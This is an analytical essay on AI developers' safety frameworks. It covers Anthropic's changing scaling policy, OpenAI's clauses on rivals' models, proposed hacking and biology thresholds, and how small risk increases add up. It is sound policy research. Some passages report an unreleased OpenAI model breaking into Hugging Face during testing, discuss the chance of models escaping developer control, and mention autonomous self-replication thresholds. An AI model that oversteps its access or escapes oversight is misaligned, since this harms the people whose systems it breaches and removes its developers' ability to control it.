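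Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would instead act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule works well for the company's own caution, because doubt leads to more protection, but it is less good at persuading anyone else. In 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be strong evidence to put before governments and competitors, but in practice it had to tell them that it was unsure how high the risk was.

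### The 2023 rule about other companies' models

Anthropic defined its levels by risk compared with a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. A model that began at level 3 might later drop to level 2 if defences improved, for example against biological or cyber attacks, or if the dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models. It wrote that those models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

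The footnote permits lowering a level when defences improve or when dangerous information spreads. Better defences make the world safer, but the spread of dangerous information only reduces the danger this model adds, as does the release of a rival's model. Instructions are equally useful to an attacker whether they come from a website or a chatbot, so the footnote is inconsistent as a measure of harm.

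Excluding rivals' models from the comparison makes more sense as a rule about incentives. If Anthropic relaxes its safeguards, websites will not publish more dangerous material in response, but a competitor may well relax its own safeguards. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model 10% more dangerous than the other's latest. After eight releases, the danger has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although each model was only 10% more dangerous than the one before. The rule stops this process, at least for the company that follows it.

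The rule would still have been hard to apply, because people post chatbots' answers online and Anthropic gave no method for separating information that had spread this way from the rest. Other developers' actions could also still affect the policy. Anthropic could imagine loosening it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI that was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected to relative thresholds more generally, because the baseline could fluctuate and was highly uncertain. It recommended an absolute limit on risk.

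### How the rule changed by 2026

| Version of the policy | How Anthropic measured the danger | Whether rivals could affect its safeguards | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Against a baseline without other advanced AI | No, except in an extreme emergency | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | For weapons, against the online resources of 2023 | Possibly, if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Restrict release and training if safeguards are not ready |
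| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk remaining after safeguards, with a comparison to rivals where relevant | Yes, if Anthropic explains the comparison | Only in certain competitive situations |

The 2024 version almost reversed the footnote. Anthropic now compared what an attacker could do using the model with what the same person could have done using the internet of 2023, so information that had spread since then would no longer make a model look safer. But another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the general commitment not to train or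 deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promised to maintain its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced abilities, it recommended that every developer make a strong argument for safety, but would not commit to meeting that standard if other developers did not.

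Anthropic promised to delay development and release as needed if it had a clear lead in highly capable models, or if every competitor with such models had strong safety measures. The promise about a lead ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, and a long delay would help rivals catch up. If a comparison with rivals' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the risk report.

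### Anthropic's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: unclear test results, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety standards alone. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which reported that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

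In the policy itself, the company also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the old approach as tying oneself to the mast, as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

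The image of Odysseus tied to the mast helps the critics more than the company, because he wanted the ropes in the expectation that he would ask to be released. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. They ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

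Anthropic's argument seems fairly strong against a long unilateral pause in training, but it is much weaker against a rule that delays release until certain safeguards work. A company can keep studying a withheld model and use it to improve the next one. By Anthropic's own account, its level 3 protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic also didn't lose its place among the leading developers during the nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. It could have given up the promise to pause training unilaterally and kept firm conditions for release.

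Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes pause without a rule requiring it to. In version 3.1 of the policy, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. But without a rule, Anthropic is also free to resume whenever it chooses.

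Under version 3, outsiders get a published argument instead of a fixed condition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concludes that the risk of Mythos Preview acting harmfully on its own is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is useful that readers can examine the reasoning, but Anthropic states no level of risk that it would have judged too high. This also matters legally because California's AI safety act, as Anterola and colleagues point out, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard. If a company writes vaguer rules, there is less to enforce.

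### Lines drawn before anyone understood the danger

Anthropic compared writing its first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and it set some of the early thresholds in the wrong place. In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own were enough to place the model at level 3. A year later, the company decided that that level of ability did not require such strong safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

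Anthropic made the opposite mistake with hacking. Its 2023 definition of catastrophic misuse was broad enough to include cyberattacks, and the release tests had to cover them. In 2024 Anthropic narrowed its thresholds to weapons and automated AI research, and put hacking on a list of abilities to investigate. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped the category, six weeks before the company announced a model it would withhold because of its hacking ability.

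In a third case, it is hard to tell a correction from a convenient change. By April 2026 Anthropic thought that, read literally, its threshold of "significant help" to people developing novel weapons already covered many existing models, so it did not separate ordinary models from dangerous ones. In late May, Anthropic revised the threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely. Two weeks later it released Fable 5, after judging that the model fell short of the threshold but that this was much less clear than before. The revision may well have been an improvement, but when a company changes a threshold just before a model approaches it, outsiders cannot easily rule out that it did so for convenience. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, most recently in July 2026.

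These cases are good evidence against keeping a threshold fixed forever, but they don't show that a company should change it while deciding whether to release a particular model. The company could, for instance, apply a looser threshold only to models it starts training after the change, and a stricter one immediately.

### A common threshold for hacking

Anterola and colleagues, who wrote their paper for a research programme on AI safety, try to replace each company's wording with minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. Companies could still set stricter ones. For hacking and biological weapons, they start with expected harm, much as in the formula H = N × p × D, and add up the harm from different kinds of attack:

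extra harm per year = Σ (q × N × P × h)

For each kind of attack, N is the number of attempts per year without AI, q is the proportion by which AI increases the attempts, P is the chance that one of the extra attempts succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the assumed values are 50,000 attempts a year, 10% more with AI, a 60% chance of success and $4 million in damage. The expected extra damage is therefore 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts.

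They repeat this for ten kinds of attack, which together cause an estimated $500 billion in harm a year without AI. They then adjust the total for the form of access.

| Form of access to a model like Mythos Preview | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
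| Developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

For comparison, they use $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. By these estimates, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. But the California figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds and break-ins.

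The authors acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the split between kinds of attack themselves. Their figures for the effect of safety filters and vetting are guesses, so the table can't show whether the classifiers on Fable 5 are good enough. They make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, for which the estimate exceeds $1 billion across the whole range.

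A more basic problem is that the same calculation gives $49.9 billion, almost fifty times the limit, even for a model that cannot complete the simulated attack at all. Taken at face value, the $1 billion limit would have ruled out public access to much weaker models, and it doesn't justify drawing the line between those models and Mythos Preview.

They propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. No model before 2026 had reached it. They fix the budget because models succeed more often when they can run for longer, so a well-funded attacker might get more from a model than the test shows.

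The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. But with the type of interval specified, a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore cross the threshold in about 18% of tests with ten attempts and about 87% of tests with a hundred. The rule needs both a minimum success rate and a fixed number of attempts.

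The case study compares Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had a hacking threshold, judged that GPT-5.5 had crossed it, and released the model with safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no such threshold but kept its more capable model from the public. The proposed rule would have applied to both. The comparison supports common thresholds as a way to make companies' decisions predictable, but it doesn't show that a company with a threshold will be more cautious.

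### Biological weapons and automated AI research

The paper could not set a threshold for biological weapons. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get an overall chance. AI may help greatly with planning and still change the overall chance very little if the practical stages remain difficult, though the paper warns that laboratory automation is making some of those stages easier. Almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, so the estimates can't be checked against real outcomes.

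The available tests don't fill the gap. Leading models already do so well on long written questions about biological threats that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. Anthropic's trials, which measured how much a model improved people's written protocols, are closer to the real danger. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82. Opus 4.5 improved them by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of two, but the company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were so small that these differences could be due to chance. For now, the paper only describes the threshold it would propose if it had estimates for each stage from a broad panel of experts.

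Once every new model passes a test, any fixed threshold based on it still requires safeguards but can't show when a model needs stronger ones. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose a series of increasingly difficult tests, with harder ones for finding new flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. They excluded one popular hacking test because the best models already solved about 93% of it.

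Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so the proposed threshold is based on the speed of progress. It is met when progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. This threshold is meant to reconcile two companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate, which produces twelve extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's was a fivefold rate for "several months". If "several" means three, that also produces twelve extra months, because (5 − 1) × 3 = 12.

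They apply this to Mythos Preview using an index that combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, but the model did not cross the threshold. A measure like this can only detect an acceleration that has already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met its own threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

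### Whether a threshold based on harm can stay fixed

If a capability threshold is meant to keep harm within a fixed limit, it has to change when defences or threats change. Suppose a society will accept no more than $1 billion a year in extra harm from a model. The capability threshold should rise when software becomes harder to attack, because a more capable model can then stay within that limit, and it should fall when more attackers appear. A developer that keeps the capability threshold fixed through such changes is in effect changing how much harm it will accept.

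Anterola and colleagues' main estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, their estimate of the harm from public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Even if it prevented all of that harm, attacks by more skilled groups would still cause about $18 billion in harm. On these figures, defences would have to improve enormously, including against attacks by skilled groups, before they justified unrestricted release.

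A fixed threshold is therefore best understood as a fixed limit on harm, with a settled way of measuring that harm and a short list of reasons for changing the capability that triggers safeguards. Better defences are one such reason, as Anthropic recognised in 2023, but the existence of equally dangerous models from rivals is not if the aim is to limit total harm. The rule for AI research similarly measures progress against the trend from a fixed period. If the trend were continually updated to include the latest acceleration, progress might never appear to break from it, however fast it became.

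## The case for comparing a model with what others already offer

A limit on total harm makes sense for a society, but no single developer controls the total. If a rival has already given attackers an equally good tool, a developer that withholds its own model prevents little harm and deprives honest users of something valuable. Supporters of comparison conclude that a developer should ask what its release would change, given what people can already get. On this view, a model that a developer rightly withheld could become acceptable to release months later because a rival had released a comparable one. OpenAI reasoned partly this way in 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 after other groups had trained similar models.

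### Why the comparison has force

Suppose, in the earlier invented example, that rivals have already equipped all 1,000 would-be attackers and that a second tool gives them no extra help. At the start, releasing the model would have added $18 million in harm, too much to justify for the $3 million it was worth to honest users. Now the release would bring the same benefit and add no harm.

But honest users can also turn to the rival, which reduces the benefit of a second release along with the harm. The argument is therefore strongest where attackers can switch easily and honest users can't. This seems realistic in some cases, since a criminal can download a model with no working safeguards, while a hospital or a bank may need a supplier that signs contracts, protects its data and fixes faults.

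Comparisons are also easier to make than estimates of total risk. Williams and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of comparing models with rivals', accept this, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. The formula H = N × p × D shows why. If the same attackers could use either of two models, the ratio of the expected harms is

(N × p₂ × D) / (N × p₁ × D) = p₂ / p₁

The number of attackers and the damage cancel out of the comparison, and the experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed most about these two quantities. A developer might find that its model raises the chance of success from 2% to 2.1%, an increase of 5%, without knowing whether the total damage is $20 million or $20 billion. But the decision may depend on that total, since a 5% increase adds $1 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. The comparison also fails if the release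 attracts new attackers.

Other industries make such comparisons. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so an equally safe train leaves the total risk unchanged, whereas a new AI model usually joins the models already in use and can add to the total. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

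### How the choice of baseline decides the result

Suppose a company tests whether people with basic training can complete one difficult step of an attack, and 40% succeed with its new model. Suppose also that its policy allows release without extra safeguards if the model raises the success rate by no more than 25% over the baseline. The same test result could pass or fail depending on which baseline the company uses.

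| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Increase with the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10% | 300% | Fails |
| Tools available in a fixed past year | 16% | 150% | Fails |
| The company's own previous model | 33% | 21% | Passes |
| A rival's current model | 38% | 5% | Passes |

If the best rival model had given only 20% success when the company finished its own model, the increase would have been 100% and the company's model would have failed on that baseline too. The company could withhold its model, wait for the rival to catch up, and then release the model with no new safeguards and no change in its test results.

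Comparing a model with a world without modern AI shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, which a government needs to know when deciding how much risk society can bear. Comparing it with the tools available in a fixed past year serves nearly the same purpose and is easier, because people know which tools existed then. The developer's own previous model is a convenient baseline for checking an update, and Williams and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. But as with the credibility scores for GPT-2, almost any model can look harmless if each version adds only a little danger to the last. Comparing a model with a rival's current one comes closest to measuring what a single release changes, but that baseline also changes the most over time.

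OpenAI has mostly used fixed years to set its thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's dangerous ability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. For speeding up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Because both baselines are tied to past years, a rival's release doesn't change them.

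In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It keeps the fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, but its lowest tier for hacking includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", without specifying a date. That tier could therefore cover more dangerous help as more capable models become public.

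### Which companies make allowance for rivals' releases

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how a model's risk compares with that of competitors' models.

| Company and date of wording | What a rival's model can affect |
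|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Required safeguards, if a rival passes or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent protection |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards, if a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels, if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold at all |
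| Microsoft, February 2025 | The estimate of how much help a model adds, since open-weight models count as existing tools |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly the same estimate, since "existing tools" might include other models |

These clauses vary considerably in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI say directly that they might lower their protections. In their clauses, Microsoft and Amazon only describe how they measure a model's danger, and Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count rivals' models, and in February 2026 it replaced the wording shown in the table.

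OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement of the clause referred to a developer that releases a high-risk system. The policy also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it, even though attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

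The same framework also lets OpenAI consider rivals without using this clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it must weigh, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". To do this, it looks at other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds and at public evidence of their safeguards. The public acknowledgement and the promise to stay more protective apply only to formal adjustments of the required safeguards, not to this ordinary review, so a rival's release could influence a decision without anyone outside the company learning of it.

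OpenAI was revising its policy by late 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" it. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not rivals' releases.

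The 2025 clause probably remained in force into the autumn. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's threshold and declared Astra the company's first Critical model for hacking. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. None of the posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announces a replacement for the Preparedness Framework.

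Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that sentence. It kept a narrower allowance for security, meaning protecting a model's weights from theft. That allowance seems easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice appears to permit comparison with open models for security, but is less clear about safety measures.

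Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model meets the critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this can make the threshold almost impossible to reach. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is necessary for it, so neither qualifies. A model could be critical only while no other developer had one that could enable the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

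### What a company must establish about its rival

Before a company lowers its safeguards, it has to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these things, and the frameworks they studied do not explain how companies would try to do so.

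Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores from tests that differ from its own, or on the rival's exaggerated claims. If it overestimates the rival's abilities, it will think attackers already have a tool that they lack, which makes the case for release look stronger than it is. The same happens if it underestimates the rival's safeguards, some of which the rival will keep secret.

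Published weights make the comparison much easier, because the company can run the rival's model itself and knows that attackers can remove that model's safeguards. But even an accurate comparison of the two models doesn't show how people will use them. Attackers may not know that the rival's model can help them, or may lack the hardware or skill to run it. Some might stay with a well-known model they already use, and succeed only when its developer relaxes the safeguards. Williams and colleagues think that attackers can usually switch models easily but that moving from a hosted model to an open one may be relatively hard.

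The argument is weaker for harms that don't involve a determined attacker. If a model gives bad medical advice or worsens someone's mental illness, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. Releasing a model as bad as a rival's would leave the total harm unchanged only if it drew users from the rival without increasing the total number of users.

Comparing a model with its rivals also helps less when the danger is that the model might escape its developer's control. Williams and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a 1% chance of escaping. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first, so the first model's existence barely reduces the second's marginal risk. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. The argument that others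 already offer equal tools therefore applies mainly to misuse, and within misuse it works best for abilities that an attacker needs to obtain only once.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with other developers' models before releasing them in August 2025. Because it planned to publish the weights of both, its researchers first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

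Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. For hacking, they let the model write and run code over many steps and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. They then compared the retrained models with both open- and closed-weight models.

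The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below its High capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. It says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

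OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separates the two issues more clearly. OpenAI first asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most of its biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

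OpenAI would have reached the same answer about the High level if no rival had existed, because for biology that level is fixed to the tools of 2021. The comparison with other open models was therefore an additional check on a model that had not crossed that threshold. Because such a check can only stop a release that the threshold allows, it is a much safer use of comparison than a clause like the one in OpenAI's framework, which can allow a release that the threshold would stop.

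The evidence for release seems good, though the word "worst-case" in the paper's title is too strong. OpenAI's own framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve, and attackers can apply next year's techniques to the published weights. Other models also matched gpt-oss on "most" tests, not all of them. Any small increase in capability from gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer to publish a model.

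### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen turn this last point into a general objection in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe compared with the last while the total danger grows to an unacceptable level.

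For example, suppose expected harm starts at $10 million a year and each new release raises it by 20%. The rule is that no release may raise it by more than 25% over what is already available. All five releases in the table pass.

| Release | Expected harm afterwards | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.0 million | 20% |
| 2 | $14.4 million | 44% |
| 3 | $17.3 million | 73% |
| 4 | $20.7 million | 107% |
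| 5 | $24.9 million | 149% |

After five releases, the total is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 times the starting figure. If developers had measured each release against the original $10 million, the second release would have failed. No company in this example has cheated, made a measurement error or lowered its safeguards to keep up with a reckless competitor. Williams and colleagues compare this gradual rise to a frog failing to notice the water heating up, and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom.

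A stricter limit on each release does not solve the problem. Developers could divide the same progress into ten releases, each raising harm by about 9.5%, and stay within a 10% limit every time. They could do this unintentionally, since companies now update their models often for commercial reasons. The problem is worse with more developers, because if five companies each make one of the releases in the table, the whole increase can happen in a year with each company contributing only one step.

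The arithmetic holds only if each release adds harm. Five models with identical abilities might together do little more damage than one, and defences can improve between releases. In the example, if defenders cut expected harm by a sixth after every release, the total would return to $10 million each time, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Risk can therefore stay stable even as the baseline moves. But a developer who compares a new model only with the latest ones would report the same 20% increase whether or not defenders were keeping up.

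Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to give up post-AI baselines. Williams and colleagues are warier of comparisons with rivals. They don't call for a ban, but they say the industry should not accept such comparisons as best practice without significant analysis and public discussion.

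### Whether others' recklessness is an excuse

Many people would reject the comparison even if the numbers were right, because one person's wrongdoing does not normally excuse another's. A drunk driver, for example, can't defend himself by pointing out that the road is already full of drunk drivers.

Supporters can reply that the drunk driver adds a new danger, while a developer who releases an equal tool may add none. On this view, the release is permissible because it adds no harm, even if a rival's bad behaviour is the reason it adds none. Refusing to release would keep the developer from being involved in attacks, but it would deprive honest users of the model without protecting the victims. This reply is reasonable when the equal tool is a published model that attackers already use. It doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control, because each release adds its own danger, much as each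 drunk driver does.

The reply also has a problem when several developers use it at once. Suppose two companies both offer an unprotected model to the 900 attackers in the earlier example who had no such tool. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because the attackers could use the other company's model. Together the two releases add $18 million of harm, but this method holds neither company responsible for it. Neither has a reason to restore its safeguards first, since the attackers would just use the other model.

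Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would still hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a developer may be in a weaker legal position if it recognised a danger, protected against it and then relaxed the protection because of a competitor, since it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable. A company that had publicly withheld a model as too dangerous would be an especially clear example.

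The moral objection seems right about what companies owe collectively, but it doesn't settle what one company should do when the others won't cooperate. That company can still try to change the others' behaviour. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly is a small step towards this, and Anthropic's 2025 wording went further by promising to press the US government to reduce the overall risk. Neither promise undoes the harm, but a company that keeps such a promise is at least not using its rivals' conduct as a convenient excuse.

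### Conditions that would limit the drift

If every developer followed OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival it cites, none could use the clause to drop below the least protective developer. But the others could still lower their standards to just above that minimum, and a developer with no such rule could lower the minimum at any time. The condition also covers safeguards but not capabilities, so more harm can still get through if models become more capable while safeguards stay the same.

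A cumulative limit would deal with the drift more directly. OpenAI requires that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, but doesn't define the word or say whether each increase is measured from the original level of risk or from the level after the last adjustment. If a company limited the total increase to 25% above the level on a fixed date, a first increase of 20% would leave room for a second of only about 4%, because 1.25 / 1.20 ≈ 1.04. Ideally the limit would cover all developers together, since each company could otherwise use up its own allowance. That would require a regulator or some other body that could add up the risk across the industry.

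Companies could also restrict what counts as an equal tool. Published weights are the best candidate, because outsiders can test them and nobody can withdraw them. A rival company might repair the safeguards on its hosted model the next day, so any exception based on that model should end when the safeguards are repaired. Under this rule, two companies could use each other's hosted models to justify offering their own only until one of them improved its safeguards, and a model that a rival had developed but not released wouldn't count at all.

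Even where a genuine equivalent exists, the argument is stronger for releasing the withheld model than for releasing it without safeguards. Release mainly benefits honest users, and most of them can get that benefit from a hosted model that blocks dangerous requests. A hosted release also fits Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare to reduce the total risk, because the developer can restrict the model later. Companies still have a financial reason to drop these protections. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring it uses in training and testing its most capable models takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that measures itself against competitors can avoid costs they don't bear, though no framework gives this as a reason for the comparison.

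## The case for withholding a model only while defences are built

When rivals are about to match a dangerous model, its developer can treat that as a deadline for building defences rather than as a reason to release the model. On this view, a capability that one developer reaches will spread whatever that developer does, so withholding a model can only delay the danger. The delay is still valuable if people use it to repair software, stockpile medical supplies or plan for attacks. The developer should therefore withhold the model until this work is finished, then release it.

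Withholding a model only while defences are built is appealing because those defences are the one change that makes the world safer whether or not the developer releases the model. This approach also doesn't require a careful company to keep withholding its model forever after others have released similar ones. Its main weakness is that the developer controls only the delay, while other people have to build the defences.

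### Toner's argument for adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner starts from an argument she mostly accepts. AI is improving quickly, including at coding and scientific research, and at some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. There are enough malicious people that some will try. Society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Some people in AI safety conclude that the only way to manage this risk is to stop such models from spreading at all. Toner thinks this conclusion is probably wrong.

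Her reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls rapidly once someone has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. The computing power to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

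Toner therefore distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can keep track of the organisations at the frontier because few can afford to train the most advanced models. But more people each year can afford to reach a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect because of the traces in the soil. Controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

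Opponents of restriction often stop there, but Toner points out that the danger remains. She proposes treating the time between when the first models gain a capability and when it becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability. Toner approves of companies keeping their most advanced models private while openly available equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to predict a capability sooner, so that preparation can begin before any developer has a finished model to withhold. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because companies had seen clear warning signs in their own tests.

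Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument doesn't cover policies aimed at the frontier, such as export controls on advanced chips, or the danger that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

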